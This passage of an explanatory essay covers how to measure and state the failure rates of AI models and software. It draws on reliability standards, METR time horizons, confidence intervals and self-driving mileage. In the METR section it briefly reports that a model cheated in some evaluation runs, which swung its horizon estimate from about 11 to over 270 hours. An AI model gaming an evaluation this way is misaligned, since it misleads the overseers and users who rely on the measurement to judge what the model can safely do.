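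Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 among the agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The least accurate agent completed 16.7 percent of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than several agents that were three or four times as accurate. The tracker's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that small Anthropic model from 2024 an accuracy of 20.5 percent on the airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.76, most of which comes from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

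The formula explains part of this pattern. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of accuracy, but an agent with 16.7 percent accuracy can't score below 0.44, while one with 50 percent can score zero. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3 percent accuracy. Using only five runs also raises the scores of inconsistent agents, because a few runs often agree by luck. With five runs, the erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

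The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. Differences between models' scores therefore partly reflect sampling. The study's preprint also used a faulty formula that gave a task a score of zero unless all its runs agreed, so its consistency figures are too low.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. Engineers can still estimate how often relays stick, for example, from records of thousands of them. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design, the manufacturing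 process or the operating procedures.

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate probabilities for random hardware failures. The standard prescribes design, review and testing methods to guard against systematic failures, with stricter methods for greater dangers.

Aviation makes a similar division. Regulators set numerical limits on how often dangerous events may happen, but according to Pai, manufacturers have so far applied those limits only to hardware items. The main guidance documents, DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They call for a rigorous process of finding and correcting mistakes, which is meant to justify confidence that the design is correct. If a developer finds an input that makes the software fail, arguing that the input is rare does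 not serve that aim. DO-178C also gives a practical reason for avoiding failure probabilities, which is that its committee did not trust the available methods for predicting software reliability.

A frozen learned model doesn't fit neatly into this division. Its failures are systematic, since the same input always produces the same wrong output. But its developers can't correct it line by line to meet a specification, because no specification exists for a task like reading scans. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical limit for such models. He therefore includes the sign detector's failure probability in a fault tree, a diagram used to combine the failure probabilities of a system's parts. He acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

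### Whether a model's mistakes are random

Kästner warns against this sort of calculation. The chapter *Planning for Mistakes* in *Machine Learning in Production* compares a learned model with the steel axle of a train. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much safety a spare adds. Software fails on specific inputs, and a second copy fails on the same ones. Even programs that different teams wrote separately often share bugs, and models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. An obstacle detector for trains could be right 99.99 percent of the time and still consistently miss wheelchair users.

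Kästner calls it "a dangerous path" to treat such mistakes as random, and advises designers to assume that any prediction may be wrong, without relying on a forecast of how often errors will occur.

The warning is right that the mistakes aren't random, but a failure rate requires only a stable mix of inputs. Pai concedes that successive images from a moving camera resemble one another, so the detector's outputs are not independent. As long as the mix of scenes stays the same, each image still has the same probability of being one that the detector gets wrong. If that probability is 10 percent, the expected number of mistakes in 1,000 images is 100, whether they are scattered or clustered.

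If failures are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities to get the chance that they all happen together. Suppose a camera takes 12 images of the same sign, and the detector misses 10 percent of images overall. The chance of missing the sign in all 12 is one in a trillion if the misses are independent, but one in ten if they come from glare or dirt that spoils all 12 images together. The expected number of misses is 1.2 in both cases. Two copies of a cancer detector that each misread 4 percent of scans would both be wrong on 0.16 percent if their mistakes were independent, but because they misread the same scans, they are both wrong on 4 percent. Pai assumes independence to derive requirements, but rules out that assumption for checking that a finished detector meets them. That check has to use realistic sequences of similar images.

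Kästner's other concern, that today's mistakes may not resemble tomorrow's, is harder to answer. Pai agrees that the failure probability stays constant only while the inputs do, and asks engineers to describe carefully the conditions in which the model will operate. That is feasible for a detector that looks for one kind of sign at airports. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do it for general-purpose agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. An agent's success rate on 165 questions from GAIA is a sound estimate for similar questions, but nobody knows how closely those questions match the requests its users will make.

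## What 99 percent accuracy means in operation

Suppose the test inputs match what users send, and a model's outputs are right 99 percent of the time. On average, one output in a hundred is then wrong. Simple arithmetic converts this rate into counts and probabilities that are easier to picture, but most of these conversions need an extra assumption, and some of those assumptions are poor.

### Wrong answers by the million

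A service that handles a million requests a day at 99 percent accuracy gives 10,000 wrong answers a day, or about one every nine seconds on average. This assumes only that the model is as accurate in use as it was in testing. Errors can cluster without changing the expected total. If the model is less accurate in Portuguese, for example, most of the 10,000 may come during the day in Brazil.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many search results, operate on a much larger scale. The New York Times asked an AI start-up called Oumi to measure how often they are wrong, and The Star reprinted the newspaper's article, *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi analysed 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual knowledge built by OpenAI. The Overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google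 had upgraded their model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the article concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. TechSpot put the number at 57 million, which is the hourly figure if a tenth of all searches returned a wrong answer. Not every search produces an Overview, so *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) calls such figures difficult to pin down. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave a lower total of up to 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. If 9 percent of answers are wrong, that total implies an Overview on half of all searches. The two estimates use the same test and differ mainly in how many answers they assume Google gives.

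Google replied that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The second objection, about the operational profile, is fair, but it doesn't show that the real failure rate is lower. Google's quoted reply included no figure for real searches.

Oumi's method had other weak points. The company used its own AI system to check the answers, and if that system misjudged 2 percent of them, the true error rate could have been between 7 and 11 percent rather than the measured 9. Google may also generate a different Overview when someone repeats a search seconds later. The Decoder pointed out that the study didn't examine whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results.

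The Overviews became more accurate between October and February, but readers were less able to check them. Among correct answers, the share whose linked websites did not fully support them rose from 37 percent to 56 percent. Combined with the accuracy rates, this means that answers both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 percent of the total to 40 percent.

### One person's share

A model that is 99 percent accurate produces an average of one wrong output per 100 uses. If each use independently carries a 1 percent risk of error, the chance of at least one wrong output in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

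Failures are often not independent, because people tend to send the same kind of request again and again. A speech recogniser might fail on every request from the 1 percent of customers with a particular accent, and on no others. If 10,000 customers each make 100 requests, the service still gives 10,000 wrong outputs. With independent failures, about 6,300 customers would get at least one. In the accent case only 100 customers get any, but the service is useless to them. Neither calculation covers an attacker, who can keep trying different inputs until one causes a failure.

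### Alarms for rare conditions

Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when a model looks for something rare. Suppose a cancer detector flags 99 percent of the people who have cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of the people who don't (its specificity). A clinic uses it to screen 100,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 has cancer.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 people with cancer. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 people without cancer, which is 999 people. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is therefore 99 out of 1,098, or about 9 percent. A function that answered "no" to everyone would be more accurate, at 99.9 percent, but would never find a cancer.

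Precision depends on how common the condition is, so a clinic can't use the precision measured on a test set with a different mix of patients. In the earlier comparison, detector A found 90 of 100 cancers and wrongly flagged 30 of 900 healthy patients, so three quarters of its alarms were true. If one person in 1,000 had cancer, fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be true. That estimate assumes that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not, because tumours found by screening are often smaller than those in patients who already have symptoms.

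An alarm that is true 9 percent of the time can still be useful, because it raises a person's estimated chance of having cancer from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, which may justify another examination. If a second test had the same sensitivity and specificity but made its mistakes independently of the first, a positive result on both would mean a 91 percent chance of cancer, whereas running the same detector on the same image again would add no information.

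### Defects per million

Manufacturers count defective items per million, and 99 percent accuracy corresponds to 10,000. Six Sigma, a quality programme that Motorola started in the 1980s, aims for 3.4, roughly 2,900 times fewer. Sigma is the symbol for standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity such as a bolt's diameter varies. The programme calls for tolerance limits six standard deviations from the average. It allows for the average to drift by 1.5 standard deviations over time, which leaves 4.5 between the average and the nearer limit. On a bell curve, 3.4 items per million fall beyond that limit. By the same convention, 99 percent accuracy is about 3.8 sigma.

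The comparison gives a sense of scale, but failure rates are harder to estimate for answers marked only right or wrong than for bolts. An inspector can measure how close each bolt comes to the limit, and so estimate a tiny defect rate from a modest sample of good bolts. A right-or-wrong mark doesn't show how close an answer came to failing. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* adds that computing sometimes requires more than Six Sigma, up to a mathematical proof of correctness. Intel estimated that the Pentium would get one division in nine billion wrong, a rate about 30,000 times lower than Six Sigma's, and still ended up replacing chips.

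An accuracy rate means little until the reader knows what is being counted. If a speech recogniser gets 99 percent of words right and its mistakes are independent, a 500-word transcript has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one wrong word. A recogniser that got 99 percent of such transcripts entirely right would be far more accurate.

An error count also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Two speech recognisers might each get one word in 100 wrong, but if one mostly drops "um" and the other sometimes drops "not", a doctor dictating "do not give penicillin" should avoid the second. One of the wrong Overviews in the New York Times article said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, which would harm few readers, but a wrong number in an answer about a drug dose could kill someone.

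The harm from each kind of mistake depends on its severity as well as its frequency, so a very rare kind can account for most of the total. If 9,999 of a day's 10,000 wrong answers waste a minute each, they waste about 167 hours altogether. The remaining one may do more harm than all the others combined if it leads to an overdose.

### Chains of steps

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each of 50 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or 61 percent. That chance falls to 50 percent at 69 steps and 37 percent at 100. To complete a 100-step task 99 percent of the time, an agent can fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

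| Accuracy | Wrong per million | Average gap at a million requests a day | Chance of at least one in 100 uses | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 0.9 seconds | Almost 100% | 7 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 9 seconds | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 10% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 14 minutes | 1% | 6,931 |
| Six Sigma | 3.4 | 7 hours | 0.03% | About 204,000 |

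The last two columns assume that failures are independent, and the last one also assumes that a single wrong step ruins the task. If failures are not independent, 50 steps that each fail 1 percent of the time could leave anywhere from 50 to 99 percent of runs free of errors. The share is 50 percent if no run contains more than one wrong step, and 99 percent if all the failures occur in the same 1 percent of runs.

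When some tasks are harder than others, an agent completes more of them than its average failure rate suggests. Suppose an agent fails 0.1 percent of steps on easy tasks and 1.9 percent on hard ones, and gets equal numbers of each. The average is still 1 percent, but the agent completes 67 percent of 50-step tasks instead of 61 percent. At 200 steps, it completes 42 percent instead of 13 percent, and nearly all of those successes are easy tasks.

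Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. A programming agent can run tests, read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine out of ten wrong steps, its effective failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and it completes 90 percent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent.

Multiplying can also overstate reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, as two copies of a cancer detector would.

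### Whether risk stays constant through a task

In practice nobody knows how many steps a task has, so researchers usually measure its length by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has timed people on software tasks and run agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent takes, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

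Using METR's early data, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure. This is the chain calculation with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50 percent horizon and t the length of a task, then

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the formula puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of T, the 90 percent horizon at a seventh and the 99 percent horizon at a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by ten.

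The model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent METR had tested, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Under the model, its 80 percent horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents rarely recovered from their mistakes, but the study didn't look at individual repairs. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and over 20 percent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant risk would imply 6 percent.

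In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original constant-risk model. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the constant-risk model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

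The risk of failure can fall during a task even if the agent doesn't grow more careful, because an agent that is still on track after an hour is probably working on a task it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of similar length and always failed on another third. The result varied between runs only on the remaining third.

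Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the longer tasks should have been much harder.

### Task lengths at 50 and 80 percent

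METR's published horizons fit a falling risk better than a constant one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from the data file that METR had online in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
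| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A constant risk would make every ratio 3.1, and a k of 0.6 would make it 6.6. The ranking of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also depends on the column, although the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses, and that the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure.

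Newer models have since overtaken these. METR published new measurements in November, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such measurements are increasingly hard to make. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50 percent horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, and the ratios in the table still hold, the 80 percent horizon would be between four and nine hours.

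The trend is better supported than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR (2026) had earlier corrected a modelling mistake that lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

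The way cheating is scored can affect the estimate far more than any of these choices. According to Metavert, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

Everyday work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The average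 would be of little use to a team that mostly does this kind of coding.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to estimate 80 percent horizons for real work inside the two companies. Faisal gives the results as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam treats the gap as evidence that the benchmark overstates what agents can do at work. He also discusses the objection that employees may have assigned some impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent.

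Nobody has a reliable estimate of the 99 percent horizon. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, Ord's original formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes, while the revised one, with k at 0.6, gives about 40 seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it puts the 99 percent horizon about 20 times higher. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if one in 50 is broken, the test can't show that any agent succeeds 99 percent of the time.

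## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

A model that gets 990 of 1,000 test questions right has a measured failure rate of 1 percent. Its failure rate in use may be different even if the test questions are typical, because it might get 7 or 14 wrong on another 1,000 questions from the same source.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the 95 percent interval is about 0.48 to 1.83 percent. If the true rate were 1.83 percent, a test of this size would produce 10 or fewer failures only one time in 40, and if it were 0.48 percent, 10 or more failures would be just as rare. The true rate could still lie outside the interval, but only if the test happened to produce an unlikely result.

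Larger tests narrow the interval slowly:

| Wrong answers | Measured failure rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tests. A rival model that gets 985 right out of a different 1,000 questions isn't clearly worse, since the interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.8 to 2.5 percent.

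### The rule of three

A test without any failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives the rule of three:

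p ≈ 3/n

About 300 clean tests therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 30,000 support a claim of 1 in 10,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule applies only when no test fails. A test plan that allows failures needs more tests, about 4.7/p if it allows one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95 percent confidence usually means software worse than the claimed limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. People easily misread it as a 95 percent chance that software which passes meets the limit. Suppose a buyer gives 300 tests each to 1,000 detectors, of which 900 misread just over 1 percent of scans and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 pass by luck, along with all 100 perfect ones, so about 31 percent of the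 detectors that pass don't meet the claimed 1 percent limit.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this requirement.

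Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They imagined an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion hours.

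The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for ten billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before failing once. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years. A precise estimate would need more than one failure, and Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten copies.

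Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by finding and repairing faults until a trend in the results predicts a low enough failure rate. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but that the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

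Another approach is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But testers can't confirm that the failures are independent. If the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, over 300 times higher, a century of testing would probably not produce any. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

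These arguments concern what anyone can show before a system goes into use. A system may well be that reliable, and years of service across many copies can later provide the evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

The arguments also depend on how fast testing can go. A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second can't process its inputs any faster in a laboratory than in the air. But for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time in Butler and Finelli's calculation falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days.

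Many learned models can be tested quickly too. A detector that reads ten scans a second on one machine could read three billion in less than four days on 1,000 machines. The difficulty is obtaining three billion scans with known diagnoses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They found that this made it more important to question whether the test set-up, and its judgments of which results were correct, could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

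### Driving mileage as evidence

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

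Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate any rare failure rate to within 20 percent, testers need about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

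Google's project became Waymo, whose driverless taxis have since covered roughly the distance in the shorter calculation. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. With that many crashes, the uncertainty due to chance alone puts the reduction between about 79 and 85 percent.

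There is less evidence on serious injuries. By the end of March, Waymo had recorded 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 percent. That implies about three crashes instead of about 50. If the human benchmark is exact and crashes are independent, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 82 to 99 percent. A large reduction is well supported, but its exact size is uncertain.

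At the 2013 human death rate, 270 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would only just support the claim that the cars were no more dangerous than the average American driver. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

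Independent research also suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

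None of these figures applies to driving in general. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, which exclude motorways. Results can also differ between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, where Waymo had driven only 7 percent of its miles by March, so a poor record there would hardly change the overall average.

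### Combining tests with other evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers built and checked it. Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, then adjust those probabilities according to how likely the test results would be at each rate. But few testers can justify a probability for every rate, and a convenient guess may make the system look safer than it is.

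Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports. For example, the system may have an even chance of failing on no more than 1 input in 10,000.
2. The assessor considers every full set of probabilities that agrees with this statement.
3. After the tests, the assessor updates each set in the usual Bayesian way.
4. The assessor reports the lowest confidence that any of the sets gives.

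Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most b, and the assessor starts with confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a stricter goal, ε. After n independent tests without a failure, the lowest confidence that the system meets the requirement is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

This formula describes the worst case. Systems that meet the goal barely meet it, and all the others narrowly miss the requirement, so these have the best chance of passing the tests.

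Suppose a system is required to fail at most once in 1,000 inputs, the goal is one failure in 10,000, and the system must pass 3,000 tests without failing. Of 1,000 hypothetical systems, 500 fail once in 10,000 inputs, and about 370 of them pass. The other 500 fail slightly more often than once in 1,000, and about 25 of them pass. Since 370 of the 395 passing systems meet the requirement, the assessor can be 94 percent confident that a system that passes meets it. If the assessor had started with 10 percent confidence that the system met the goal, instead of 50 percent, the same tests would justify only 62 percent confidence that it meets the requirement.

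The starting confidence needs evidence of its own. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing it from records of a model's development and from mathematical checks that small changes to an input don't alter the output. Such evidence can help with moderate requirements, but it doesn't remove the problem of a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must practically believe in the million hours before testing begins.

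Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, further clean tests can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence. Suppose that for 5 of the 500 systems that miss the requirement, all the tests have the same outcome, as if the testers had repeated one test. Those five will almost certainly pass however long testing continues. Confidence is then about 93 percent after 3,000 clean tests and peaks at 98 percent after 7,000, but falls to 83 percent after 30,000. By then, even most systems that fail only once in 10,000 inputs would have failed, so a clean record is increasingly likely to mean that something is wrong with the tests.

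### Tests that differ from use

All these calculations assume that test inputs are a random sample of what the system will receive in use. Running more tests doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. The detector, for example, misreads scans from mobile machines more often than scans from fixed ones. Testing 100,000 scans instead of 1,000 narrows the interval, but if only one test scan in ten comes from a mobile machine, the measured failure rate will still be too low for a hospital that uses mobile machines for most of its scans.

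If testers record the two kinds of scan separately and test enough of each, the hospital can recalculate the failure rate for its own patients. With only 100 mobile scans and 10 failures, the true rate for mobile scans could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a similar weighting into its method for classifiers. The method divides the possible inputs into regions, estimates how often inputs from each region arise in use, and examines how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong answer.

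A good match can also disappear after the test because of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the right answers. A hospital may buy new scanners, or a government may change a tax rate, making answers based on the old rate wrong. The system can change too. A model upgrade to Google's AI Overviews made their earlier accuracy figure obsolete. Pan and colleagues advise developers to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A company that updates its model every month and claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could need 30,000 new failure-free tests each month, unless it can show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour.

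### Wrong answer keys

Testers also need to know the right answers. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If correct work had been marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52 percent on the original set.

Even a few wrong answer keys matter when failures are rare. If a model's true failure rate is 1 percent and 2 percent of the keys mark a right answer as wrong, its measured rate will be about 3 percent. Adding questions of the same quality makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 3 percent. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free tests, testers need almost perfect keys, because a single wrong key can add a false failure.

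Faulty answer keys can also hide failures. A radiologist who missed a tumour may have labelled the scan "no cancer", and a detector that misses the same tumour is then marked right. If a test catches only half of a model's wrong outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no observed failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Testers often recheck the answers marked wrong because there are few of them. Correcting these can only lower the measured failure rate, so testers should also recheck a sample of the answers marked right.

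### Repeated runs and clustered failures

Testers often run each question several times to measure a language model's consistency, but ten runs of one question provide less evidence about its failure rate than ten different questions. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information. For n runs in total, with m runs per question, it is

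n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how closely the outcomes for one question agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. Take 300 clean runs made up of 30 questions with ten runs each. If ρ is 0, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 percent. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 tests and the limit is about 5.5 percent. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the limit is about 10 percent.

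Runs without any failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count questions instead of runs. The difference can be large. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports 267 runs covering only nine chemical substances, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from 9 to 267.

Failures can cluster in the field too. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events, and Pony AI's had about three times. The two companies' margins of error should therefore be about 1.4 and 1.7 times as wide, respectively, as those from a calculation that assumes independence.

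### What a complete claim contains

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, specifies the operating conditions and documents the evidence. The evidence should include the sample, the interval and the date. For a language model, the definition must state whether "I don't know" or a partly correct answer counts as a failure, because that choice can change the result more than any statistical refinement.

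A complete claim for an imaginary cancer detector might read as follows:

> In June 2026 we tested version 4 of the detector on 1,000 scans, one per patient, chosen at random from everyone screened at three named hospitals in 2023. We counted a failure whenever its answer disagreed with a biopsy or two years of follow-up. It failed on 10 scans, missing cancer in 6 of them. The failure rate was 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

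A hospital can compare its own patients and scanners with that description. It should also note that the scans were about three years old at the time of the test because nobody could confirm the diagnoses sooner.

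## Failure rates when an attacker chooses the inputs

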